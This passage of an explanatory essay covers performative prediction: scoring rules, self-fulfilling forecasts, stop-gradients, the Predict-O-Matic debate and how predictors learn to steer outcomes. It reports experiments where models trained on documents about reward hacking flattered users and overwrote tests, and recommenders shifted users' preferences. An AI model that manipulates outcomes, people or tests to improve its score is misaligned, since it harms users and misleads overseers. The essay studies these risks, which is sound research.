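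For two outcomes, a well-chosen rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The error depends on g/g′, so the rule's designer needs a function whose slope is always large compared with its value, such as an exponential. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.2 and K = 20, the forecaster's best announcement is within one percentage point of the truth.

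The drawback is that the stakes depend heavily on how likely the event is. With K = 20, a small misreport costs the forecaster almost nine million times as much when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. Nobody could pay a person on that scale, and Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI model trained this way might predict much worse at low probabilities, where the stakes are small. The forecaster also earns more under the exponential rule when the event is more likely, so she would still want it to happen, though she could no longer gain much by misreporting.

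They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, even if forecasts stay between 25% and 75%. Suppose L = 1. If the rule keeps the error below about 0.7 points, it must penalize the same small misreport at least seven times as heavily at some probabilities in that range as at others. If it keeps the error below 0.07 points, the ratio is more than 10²⁰.

With three or more outcomes, for any given L, there is an amount of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, however impractical the rule. When L is small, this unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to L. Trying to extend the exponential rule shows some of the difficulty. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will fail, be rescued or survive unaided, under a rule that climbs steeply with the probability of failure. The rule heavily penalizes errors about failure itself. But if depositors react to how the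 newspaper divides the remaining probability between rescue and survival, it could make failure likelier by misstating that division. The penalty for the misstatement would have to outweigh the steep gain in score from making failure likelier.

### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the errors in simulations with five possible outcomes and the quadratic rule. They drew a random distribution over the outcomes for each of the five forecasts that assign probability 1 to a single outcome, and assumed that any other forecast produces the corresponding mixture of those five distributions. They dropped 52 of the 1,000 simulated worlds because the search for the best forecast took more than two minutes.

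In the remaining 948, the average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. A forecaster who put one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low would have an error of 0.1. The median error was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance from the honest forecast was 0.152.

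The bound based on the forecast's influence alone was far too pessimistic, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. Influence correlated only weakly with error (0.31), and the position of the honest forecast mattered more. A second bound also uses the distance between the announced forecast and an even split over the five outcomes. It exceeded the error by only 0.064 on average, but nobody can calculate it until the forecast is announced.

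These simulated worlds respond far more strongly to forecasts than most real ones would. Changing which outcome the forecaster announces as certain leads to a completely unrelated distribution of outcomes. The simulated forecasters also knew exactly how the world would respond and searched for the best announcement. The average error of 0.1 is therefore better evidence that the problem can be large than of how large it usually is.

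### A patient just below the threshold

The bounds assume that the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, but many institutions act on thresholds. Suppose a hospital gives a patient extra care only if the forecast probability of death is above 70%. The patient has a 10% chance of dying with the extra care and a 90% chance without it.

No forecast is correct. If the model forecasts 90%, the patient gets the care and the risk falls to 10%. If it forecasts 10%, the patient doesn't get the care and the risk is 90%. A model scored on squared error does best like this:

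| Forecast of death | Extra care | Chance of death | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 90% | 0.73 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 10% | 0.46 |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | 0.73 |

The forecast that scores best is a 70% chance of death, the highest forecast at which the patient is still denied care. Without care, the chance of death is 90%, so the forecast is 20 points too low. The 70% forecast also scores best under the logarithmic rule.

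The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the hospital gave extra care for forecasts above 40% instead, the quadratic rule would favour a forecast just over 40%, and the patient would get the care. A forecaster whose best report is near a threshold above 50% loses less if the event happens, and one whose best report is near a threshold below 50% loses less if it doesn't. Whether she scores better when the patient survives therefore depends on a threshold that the hospital may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

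The hospital could also change the score by adding 0.5 whenever the patient survives. The rule is still strictly proper in the ordinary sense, but the expected score is now −0.08 for a forecast of 70% and about −0.01 for one of 71%, so the forecaster does better by reporting 71%, and the patient gets the care. This works only because the hospital has told the forecaster which outcome it prefers, an approach that later work applies to scoring advice. However, a forecast of 71% for a patient with a 10% risk is even less accurate than the 70% forecast was.

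### Scoring accuracy alone

The quadratic rule rewards predictable outcomes as well as accurate forecasts, so one remedy is to subtract the reward for predictability. Boeken and colleagues show how to do this when many outcomes follow from the same forecast. If a forecaster announces p for n similar cases and the event happens in a share h of them, she loses

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance, since h would usually differ a little from p even if the forecast were exactly right. If she announces 60% for 100 patients and 75 of them have the event, she loses 0.0225 − 0.0019, or about 0.021. On average, the loss equals the squared error (f(p) − p)², so the expected loss is zero for every honest forecast and positive for every dishonest one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results of Oesterheld and colleagues, which concern scores based on a single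 outcome.

The method needs at least two outcomes that the same forecast has influenced in the same way. A lender has many, but a newspaper forecasting a run on one particular bank has only one. The method also needs an honest forecast to exist, and none exists for patients like the one above. Their expected loss is 0.04 at a forecast of 70% and at least 0.36 at any forecast that triggers care, so the forecaster would still announce 70% and the patients would still go without care.

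### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a forecaster whom the user can audit, as a court might demand a bank's documents after it misreports an important figure. Chan starts from b, the event's probability before any forecast influences it, and wants the forecaster to announce b. In Chan's "drift" model, the forecast pulls the probability towards itself:

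f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b,

where α is the strength of the pull. In the "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. In both models, an audit is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her announcement is from b, and she pays a penalty if it does.

Chan proves that, unless b is 0%, 50% or 100%, no strictly proper rule makes announcing b the best choice, however large the penalty. The expected penalty grows roughly with the square of the misreport, so a very small misreport costs almost nothing, while what she gains from it grows in direct proportion to its size. With the quadratic rule and the drift model, if the expected penalty is (A/2)(p − b)², her best forecast is

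b + α(2b − 1)/(A + 2 − 4α),

provided the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. If b is 70% and α is 0.2, she announces 76.7% without audits, 72.5% if A = 2 and 70.7% if A = 10. Audits reduce the exaggeration without eliminating it.

In numerical tests of the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, all strictly proper, forecasters exaggerated under drift and were too cautious under reversion. The rule that kept forecasts closest to b depended on the model, so a user who doesn't know how people will react can't tell which rule to choose.

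Chan proposes abandoning strictly proper rules and paying the forecaster a fixed salary, minus a penalty if she fails an audit. Because the salary doesn't depend on the outcome, she gains nothing by steering events, and she minimises the penalty by announcing b. But the auditor has to know something about b, and outcomes can't reveal it directly because the forecast has already changed the probability. Chan concedes that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one, that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that a forecaster may also need an incentive to learn the probability.

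### Which honesty a user needs

The reversion model shows how much Chan's standard of honesty differs from that of Oesterheld and colleagues. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. In Chan's formula, publishing 90% cuts her chance to about 64%, while a forecast of about 78% would be correct once published.

A reader who wants to know who will win needs the 78%, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard. In principle, a reader who knew the response and the scoring rule could work backwards from a dishonest forecast, for example by inferring 87.5% from the announced 100% in the earlier table. But in Oesterheld and colleagues' setting only the forecaster knows the response, and readers who corrected the number would probably react to it differently, which would change the response.

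The 90% forecast may be more useful to the candidate's campaign manager, who is deciding how hard to work on turnout, and to the hospital. If the forecaster ignores her score and announces that the patient has a 90% risk without extra care, the patient gets the care and will probably live. That forecast is the most useful one available, even though its expected squared error is 0.73.

Chan's standard also has a weakness, because "before any influence" can be ambiguous. If the hospital used to give extra care to everyone, the patient's risk without a forecast was 10%. Announcing 10% now would lead the hospital to withhold that care, raising the risk to 90%. Forecasters can remove this ambiguity about the baseline by stating which treatment the forecast assumes. Chan also notes that if every possible forecast changes the probability, the forecaster cannot avoid influencing the event and has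 to ask which influence is best for the user.

Accuracy after publication is still worth having because, as Hudson describes, its absence causes two harms. A forecaster who profits from predictability may push inflation, crime or health in whatever direction is easiest to forecast. Her forecasts are also less useful for making decisions, because they usually stop being her best estimate once she takes their effects into account. A fixed point is certain to remove only the second harm, since a forecast can be exactly right and still hurt the person it is about, as with the credit applicant. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that other things matter besides fixed points. They would prefer an AI system that didn't consider its influence on the world at all or, failing that, one that chose good fixed points over bad ones.

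## Which fixed point a predictor reaches, and whether that makes it an optimizer

A predictor that always announces a fixed point is honest, but if there are several, honesty doesn't determine which one it announces. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run is exactly right at 10%, 60% or 90%, and most depositors would much rather read 10%. The number they read depends on how the newspaper makes its forecast, and some methods don't end at any of the three.

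### Where each procedure ends

Suppose the newspaper uses repeated retraining on many similar banks, so that a forecast of p is followed by a forecast of f(p). Between 10% and 60%, fewer runs follow than the newspaper announced, so each round lowers the forecast. Between 60% and 90%, more runs follow, so each round raises it:

| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
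| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

Every starting forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and every one above 60% leads to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would reproduce itself, but the response is so steep there that a small error grows by about 22% each round.

A newspaper that tries to maximize its score behaves differently. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic rule that subtracts twice the squared error from 1. An honest forecast of p then earns p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 at 10% and 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 at 90%. If the newspaper instead forecasts a run at 100%, the chance of a run is 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 94.6%. It earns 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its average score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892, which is higher than it earns from an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

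| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

If the newspaper has to be honest, 10% and 90% tie for the best score, and 60% scores worse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast between other honest forecasts never scores best. If the newspaper may announce anything, it announces 100%.

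A newspaper could also improve its score gradually, moving its forecast a little at a time in whichever direction scores better once people have reacted. Its forecast ends at 100% if it starts above about 52%, and at about 3% if it starts lower. With a forecast of about 3%, the chance of a run is about 8%, but no nearby forecast scores better. If two newspapers start at 55%, the one that retrains brings the chance of a run down to 10%, while the one that improves its score gradually pushes it up to nearly 95%.

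### Stop-gradients

The two newspapers part ways because of one term in a formula. The slope of the expected squared error, as the forecast changes, is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Retraining leaves out the right-hand term, which comes from the forecast's effect on the chance of a run. At a forecast of 90%, the left-hand term is zero and the right-hand term is 0.64 × (−0.8), or about −0.51, so raising the forecast by one percentage point cuts the expected error by about 0.005. A stop-gradient deletes the right-hand term. The name comes from an instruction in machine-learning software that tells a program to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a slope.

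In *Partial Agency* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski observes that when beliefs and reality don't match, we want to change the beliefs and leave reality alone. A stop-gradient has that effect, because it allows improvement in only one direction.

Ordinary training includes a stop-gradient without anyone adding it, because the outcome enters the calculation as a bare number, with no record that the forecast helped to cause it. Suppose the newspaper announces a 90% chance of a run, and runs follow that forecast nine times in ten. When a run happens, the training program compares 0.9 with 1 and pushes the forecast up. When no run happens, it compares 0.9 with 0 and pushes the forecast down nine times as hard. On average the pushes cancel, and the forecast stays at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every such update equals the stop-gradient step on average, and that small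 steps lead to a nearby fixed point if the world's response there is weak enough. Small steps can also prevent overshooting, as they did for the two navigation apps that moved only halfway to the latest travel time.

Other training methods put the deleted term back. In a policy-gradient method, the program tries slightly different forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Around 90%, a forecast of 95% scores about 0.86 on average and one of 85% scores about 0.76, because each is scored on the runs it produced, so the program moves up, away from the honest forecast. A program that tries forecasts at random, records the average score of each and picks the highest will also end at 100%, and neither program needs any information about depositors.

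When a predictor is trained only on past data, no forecast has influenced that data, so no training method can find such an influence. This doesn't determine what the predictor will do once people read its forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) points out that several policies can fit the same historical data equally well, including "consequence-blind" policies, which ignore the consequences of their own forecasts, and policies that take those consequences into account.

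### Regret

The two standards of regret favour opposite forecasts here. Oesterheld and colleagues use the more lenient one, which scores a rival on the outcomes that the learner's own forecasts produced. Their rival is an expert who knows the true probability of the outcome after each of the learner's forecasts, but not the outcome itself.

If the newspaper always announces 100%, runs follow 94.6% of the time. The expert would announce 94.6% and score 0.898 on average, against the newspaper's 0.892, and this gap of about 0.006 never shrinks. A newspaper that always announces 90% has no regret, since the expert would announce 90% too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret of this kind goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts don't have to converge, so a newspaper that switched between 10% and 90% forever would also have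 no regret.

The bandit methods set a stricter standard, which only learners that find the performative optimum meet. By that standard, the honest forecast of 90% has a regret of 0.072 per round, because announcing 100% would have earned 0.892.

The choice of expert needs care even under the lenient definition. If the learner were compared with the best forecaster in hindsight, that expert would have predicted every outcome with certainty and scored 1 each time. Minimising regret would then mean maximising the score, and the newspaper would announce 100% again.

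### The Predict-O-Matic argument

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict anything its users ask about. An intern at the company worries that several predictions could each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose among them somehow. The characters go on to disagree about nearly everything, and Demski doesn't vouch for any of them. The intern's worry can be spelled out as an argument that an honest predictor is an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possibilities for the one that ranks highest by some criterion:

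1. People act on the machine's predictions, so more than one prediction may be a fixed point.
2. The machine models how the world will respond to its own output.
3. It searches for a prediction that will still be correct after people have heard it.
4. When it finds several, it picks one by some criterion.
5. Picking the prediction also picks what happens, so the machine steers the world by that criterion.

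The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the bank example shows that the stakes can be high even when every prediction is accurate. But all the premises about how the machine works are open to doubt.

### Does it have to know itself?

The argument seems to need a machine that recognises its own output. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed building an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions, that couldn't do this because its model of the world would contain no concept of "me". It might know all about newspapers, depositors and banks without knowing that one of the forecasts in the newspaper was its own.

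In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell argued that we should expect this by default. A machine doesn't automatically know its own code, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains. If the Predict-O-Matic appears in its own data, it will model itself as it models everything else. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He said that training tends to favour simple models, and that a machine that modelled itself separately would have to store its prediction method twice. He argued that reusing the method would be simpler, and that the machine would then identify with its model of itself.

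Maxwell answered that someone can assume all staplers behave alike without thinking they are all the same stapler. That seems right, but I doubt this distinction would make the bank's depositors any safer. To find a fixed point, the machine only needs a good guess at what the newspaper will print, and reusing its own method would give it one.

Maxwell also objected that a machine that is still computing its prediction can't yet have access to the result. Demski replied that the machine may have a good deal of information about the result already, if its past output has been regular enough to learn from.

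Maxwell later weakened his own case. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he described three ways for a machine to reach fixed points without any self-knowledge:

- It believes that some predictor, possibly another machine, is always right. As it drafts its account of the future, it rejects any draft in which that predictor turns out to be wrong, and so keeps revising until the predictor's forecast and the outcome agree.
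- It simulates a predictor that simulates a predictor, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and gives a crude answer. Each layer above then works out what would happen if people heard the answer from the layer below.
- Its users keep asking the same question, and each time it takes into account how people reacted to its last answer.

The nested simulations and the repeated questions both apply f repeatedly, as retraining does. A stack of 15 simulated newspapers whose innermost copy guessed 55% would reach 10.4%, as in the table, before the real newspaper printed anything. Asking 15 times would also reach 10.4%, but depositors would read each forecast.

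Byrnes also replaced his first proposal, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and described a way the new plan could fail in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. If a system that learns by filling in hidden parts of its data interacts with people and builds those interactions into its model of the world, it can start giving manipulative answers. In the discussion of that post, a reader objected that gradient descent doesn't reward a system for making later predictions easier, and Byrnes admitted that he had made much the same argument a few weeks before. That dispute is about whether training teaches a system to use its influence, which is separate from whether the system knows it has any.

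### Does it search?

Some algorithms search for fixed points. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, searches for them exhaustively, and a designer can add a rule for picking the best one. But it takes a very large amount of computation, and Demski regards it as unlike ordinary machine learning, which adjusts its output towards what it has seen and may cycle forever. The two navigation apps that alternated between 42 and 30 minutes never reached the only fixed point, so they were not choosing among fixed points.

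In the discussion of Maxwell's dualism post, Lukas Finnveden argued that training would produce the search anyway. If a model stumbles on a way of finding fixed points, its predictions come true, so training will keep it. Maxwell replied that training only fits a model to a set of past situations and outcomes. Finnveden's argument depends on the training data reacting to the model's predictions, and he granted that a model trained on data that didn't react and then frozen probably wouldn't behave this way.

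Demski thinks the line between searching for a fixed point and not searching for one is blurry. Suppose someone often asks the Predict-O-Matic what he will do next, and tends to do whatever it predicts. The predictions make his behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the more regular pattern, and over time he mostly does the things he is most likely to do when they are predicted. The man and the machine reach a fixed point together, although neither searches for one.

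Maxwell gives an example of a search that does not look like one. A program might use beam search, writing out a million possible futures in parallel and dropping the implausible ones as it goes. If the futures contain a trusted predictor, the program drops those in which the predictor was wrong. In the remaining futures the prediction came true, often because somebody acted on it.

### Does it have a criterion?

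A newspaper that starts at 65% and retrains ends at 90% without ever comparing 90% with 10%, so we can't say it prefers a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a predictor could be safer because the fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting point, not on a goal.

The starting point isn't a reliable way of telling whether a procedure has a goal, because the newspaper that climbed towards a higher score also ended in different places from different starts. A better test is to change the score in a way that leaves accuracy alone, like the hospital's bonus of 0.5 whenever a patient survives. Here is what each kind of newspaper announces if it gets the same bonus whenever there is no run:

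| Procedure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Best-scoring honest forecast | 10% or 90% | 10% |
| Best-scoring forecast of any kind | 100% | About 3% |

Retraining ignores the bonus because the likelihood of a run affects its calculation only through the accuracy of the forecast. The other two change what they announce, which changes what happens to the bank, so the intern's argument applies to them but not to retraining.

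Because retraining has no criterion for choosing among fixed points, nothing in it steers away from the bad one, and a bank whose forecast starts at 65% still fails nine times in ten. Retraining also can't stay at the 60% fixed point, and in general it ends only at forecasts to which the world returns after a small disturbance. Where the bank ends up therefore depends as much on the depositors as on the newspaper.

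A search that does use a criterion can use one other than the score. Maxwell's program, for example, keeps the future it rates most plausible, and so makes that prediction true. Whether that future would be good is unknown.

### The oracle game and epistemic decision theory

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the two kinds of predictor with a game. One player chooses the forecast p and the other chooses q, a belief about the outcome. The forecaster's payoff is the score of p when outcomes follow q, and the believer's payoff is the score of q when outcomes follow f(p). When they choose simultaneously, a Nash equilibrium has p = q = f(p), so the forecast is a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first, knowing the believer will respond, she announces the performative optimum. In the bank example, simultaneous play allows 10%, 60% or 90%, and moving first gives 100%.

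Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is evidence for. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves asked what each would recommend if the acts were beliefs and the aim was accuracy. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of succeeding equals his confidence that he will, so any degree of confidence is a fixed point. But his expected score under the quadratic rule is best at probabilities of 0 and 1, so if he counted the effect of his beliefs on the outcome, he would choose to be certain of either success or failure.

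In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children may come out to play, each with probability 1 − c/2, where c is Emily's confidence that the child in front of her exists. If she is certain that the child exists, each of the ten has a 50% chance of appearing, and her total expected squared error is at least 2.5. If she becomes certain that the child doesn't exist, all ten will appear, and her total error can fall to 1. So if she aims for overall accuracy, it seems she should believe something she can see is false. Greaves found that one variant of the causal theory handles most of her cases well, but that none of the theories gives the intuitive answer in cases like this one.

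In that variant, the believer reconsiders until her choice still looks best given that she has made it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, this would lead to the equilibria of the oracle game, and so to honest forecasts, while the evidential theory would lead to the performative optimum.

An oracle built on causal decision theory would not necessarily be honest. The equilibrium result assumes that the forecaster treats her forecast as having no causal effect on the outcome, but a forecast printed in a newspaper does affect the outcome through its readers. An oracle that reasoned causally and understood its readers would take that effect into account. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore requires a "lonely" causal decision theory, which also ignores the oracle's influence on other agents, and the oracle's honesty depends mostly on this added condition.

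### Language models that read about AI

Language models may face a version of this problem in which people make the predictions. A language model learns to predict how text continues, and its developers then have it write the replies of an AI assistant. If its training text mostly shows AI systems scheming against people, a devious reply may be a good prediction of what an AI assistant would write, and the model's prediction is also its behaviour. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), and suggested that developers filter such text out of the training data or give more weight to text about AI systems that behave well.

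Experiments support the basic mechanism. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described, but did not demonstrate, its supposed habit of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in ways that the developers didn't intend. The model became more inclined to flatter users and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check its code. Further standard training removed the most severe of these behaviors.

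In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. The models chose misaligned actions more often when trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI systems, and extra documents about well-behaved systems cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not erase them.

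Both teams wrote the extra documents themselves and chose how many to include, so the results show that text about AI can shape a model's conduct, but they are much weaker evidence of how far existing novels, news stories and safety papers have done so. Both teams also ran the process only once. Outside these experiments, retraining is repeated, because people write about how today's models behave and developers train the next models on that writing. If the response is weak, this process will settle at the same fixed point wherever it begins. If the response is steep enough to have several fixed points, as the bank's is, the stories people told about AI before any of these systems existed may strongly affect which one the process reaches. I don't know of any experiment that has tested which is the case.

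## Whether predictors learn to influence the events they forecast

In the bank-run example, any newspaper that wants a good score has an incentive to announce a 100% chance of a run and push its readers towards one, but a newspaper that merely retrains on past outcomes doesn't act on that incentive. Showing that influencing events would improve a predictor's score is therefore not enough to show that a trained predictor will try to influence them.

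Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

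Suppose a news site uses a recommender system to choose the articles each reader sees, and scores it on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the rest away, because that would raise its score. But the incentive stays hidden from the system if it learns only from the current click and gets no information about who comes back.

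### Four routes from incentive to habit

Ordinary training hides the incentive because of the stop-gradient, which treats each outcome as given. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to use its influence anyway:

- **Internal search.** The model compares possible predictions by their expected score and picks the best, either because its designers built it to or because training happened to produce a model that does.
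- **Selection by something other than gradients.** Developers keep the best-scoring copies of a model, or customers abandon the firms whose predictions score worse.
- **Generalisation.** A model learns only from historical data, and its owners then use it where it knows that its predictions affect events.
- **Other training methods.** Developers build a powerful model by some process that doesn't rely on gradient updates.

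The Predict-O-Matic argument is about internal search, but selection can have the same result without any planning. Suppose 100 towns each have a newspaper and a bank like the one above. Half the newspapers always announce 90% and half always announce 100%, and each year their publisher replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The newspapers that announce 100% score better, so soon nearly every newspaper announces 100%, even though no editor has thought about influencing the outcome.

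Generalisation is the hardest route to check in advance, because a model that ignores the effects of its forecasts and one that would exploit them can fit historical data equally well. Hudson's list has no obvious place for policy-gradient methods. They use gradients, but in the bank example they still led the predictor away from the honest forecast. Developers now use these methods to train language models to forecast.

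Hudson also ran an experiment in which a simulated decision maker chose among eight actions after reading a model's forecast of each action's outcome. The training rewarded the model for its effect on that choice. The model's forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, because it steered the decision maker towards actions that were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

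If the model forecast an action's outcome poorly, it could raise its score by making that action look unattractive. Once the decision maker avoided the action, training did little to correct the forecast, so the problem reinforced itself. Pretraining the model on historical data made no major difference. But Hudson deliberately put the influence into the gradient, so the experiment shows what can happen once an incentive is revealed and provides little evidence about how likely any of the four routes is.

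### Toy learners that invest in easier targets

Krueger and colleagues tested the selection route directly. In their simplest test, a predictor guesses two random numbers each round, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for the current round is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round.

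Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the predictor's loss each round but removes the variance of the first number. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a predictor that always guesses zero loses 2 a round on average, and one that always guesses just over 0.5 loses about 1.25. This creates an incentive to guess higher, but ordinary training hides it because each update responds only to the current round, in which a higher guess is worse. Predictors trained this way almost never learned to guess higher.

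The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often began to guess above 0.5. This happened more with larger populations, which were more likely to contain a learner that guessed high by accident, and with shorter intervals, which gave selection more chances to copy that learner.

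A second test used a game in which an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses one point in the next. The designers set the agent to care only about the current round, so it should always defect. Cooperating means that it has started to give up points now to gain more later. Agents with ordinary training passed, while those trained with population-based training in large populations often cooperated.

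Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed this test without any selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last choice gets most of its data on cooperating from rounds that follow cooperation. Rewards are higher in those rounds, so its estimate for cooperating ends up too high. In effect, Q-learning rates an action by what the action is evidence for, as evidential decision theory does.

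Their remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner makes the next round easier, a rival gets the benefit. Swapping brought results on both tests back close to those of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

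Swapping did not work well in a third, more elaborate environment, a simulated news site. Showing an article to one type of reader made that type more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made readers' interests and the mix of reader types change faster. After a few hundred rounds, nearly all readers were usually of a single type.

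Some of this drift also happened under ordinary training, because the researchers had built it into the environment. The relevant comparison is therefore between equally accurate recommenders. Those from population-based training caused more drift than ordinarily trained ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This fits the idea that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive.

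Another limit of context swapping, which these tests don't reveal, is that it removes only the benefits that arrive later. A forecast of a bank run changes the outcome it is scored on, so a newspaper that moved to a new town every day would still do best by announcing a 100% chance of a run.

### Recommender systems and users' preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar incentive in recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over the long term. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because the site has more content on a subject, so a system rewarded for future engagement gains by moving users towards the easier ones.

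In one simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed users towards nearly the same preferences. A short-sighted recommender, designed only to satisfy current preferences, had a weaker version of the same effect. When users got random recommendations instead, their preferences stayed spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On a measure of unwanted change, the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences.

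The short-sighted system shifted users' preferences as a side effect, since its objective didn't reward it for what users would want later. The extra shift under the long-term system is evidence that it responded to an incentive to change those preferences. Neither result shows that a system planned to change people. The long-term system could have learned which recommendations tend to precede more clicks without representing users' preferences as something to alter.

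These results all come from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The experiment on Google's search results measured where people clicked, not whether their interests changed. A field study that found such changes would still have to compare users randomly assigned to long-term and short-sighted systems to tell whether the changes resulted from the system's incentive to influence users or were a side effect.

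### People who bet on events they can change

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price of a share serves as a forecast. A forecaster scored on accuracy usually gains when events become more predictable, whereas a trader who can change the event gains most by making something unlikely happen, since a share bought at 5 cents pays back twenty times its price. Cases of traders manipulating events show that people respond to rewards for influence, but they don't show that accuracy scores lead anyone to make the world more predictable.

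The main recent case is still an allegation. Allyn (2026), in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, reports an investigation into suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where a weather station's readings settled bets on the prediction market Polymarket. According to NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike*, the temperature reading briefly passed 21°C on 6 April, and on 15 April it jumped to nearly 22°C after staying around 18°C for most of the day. Other stations nearby recorded no such spikes. Minutes before the second spike, a trader had bet heavily against a high of 18°C. The French weather service complained to the police, citing suspected tampering or a break-in to its systems.

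NDTV Profit puts the winnings at about $37,000, while The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* mentions one account with a profit of $21,000. It also reports that betting on the airport's temperature was more than double its usual volume on the two days.

If someone did tamper with the sensor, they changed only the record of the weather. As in predictive policing, a forecast is scored against what someone records. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather as largely beyond human control, which makes it harder to use inside information in weather markets. A market that relies on a single thermometer is still vulnerable to tampering.

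Trading on inside information is a separate offence from influencing the event. ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) covers a US soldier arrested over bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. He is accused of betting on inside information, not of trying to bring about the capture to win.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes older cases. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate election, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll, possibly fake, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. On the market PredictIt, a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Kid Rock then said he would take a "hard look" at running. A political scientist who followed the affair thought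 the pollster mainly wanted attention and secondarily wanted to move the market. The pollster denied wanting to move the market.

Another case is a project that paid people to predict which scientific findings would replicate. The replications would take years, so the project based some prizes on an estimate computed from all the participants' answers. In one round, the organisers found that about a third of the answers came from a coordinated group, which could have moved the estimate that decided its own prizes. They reported that the attack would have changed some forecasts and prizes, but less than they had feared.

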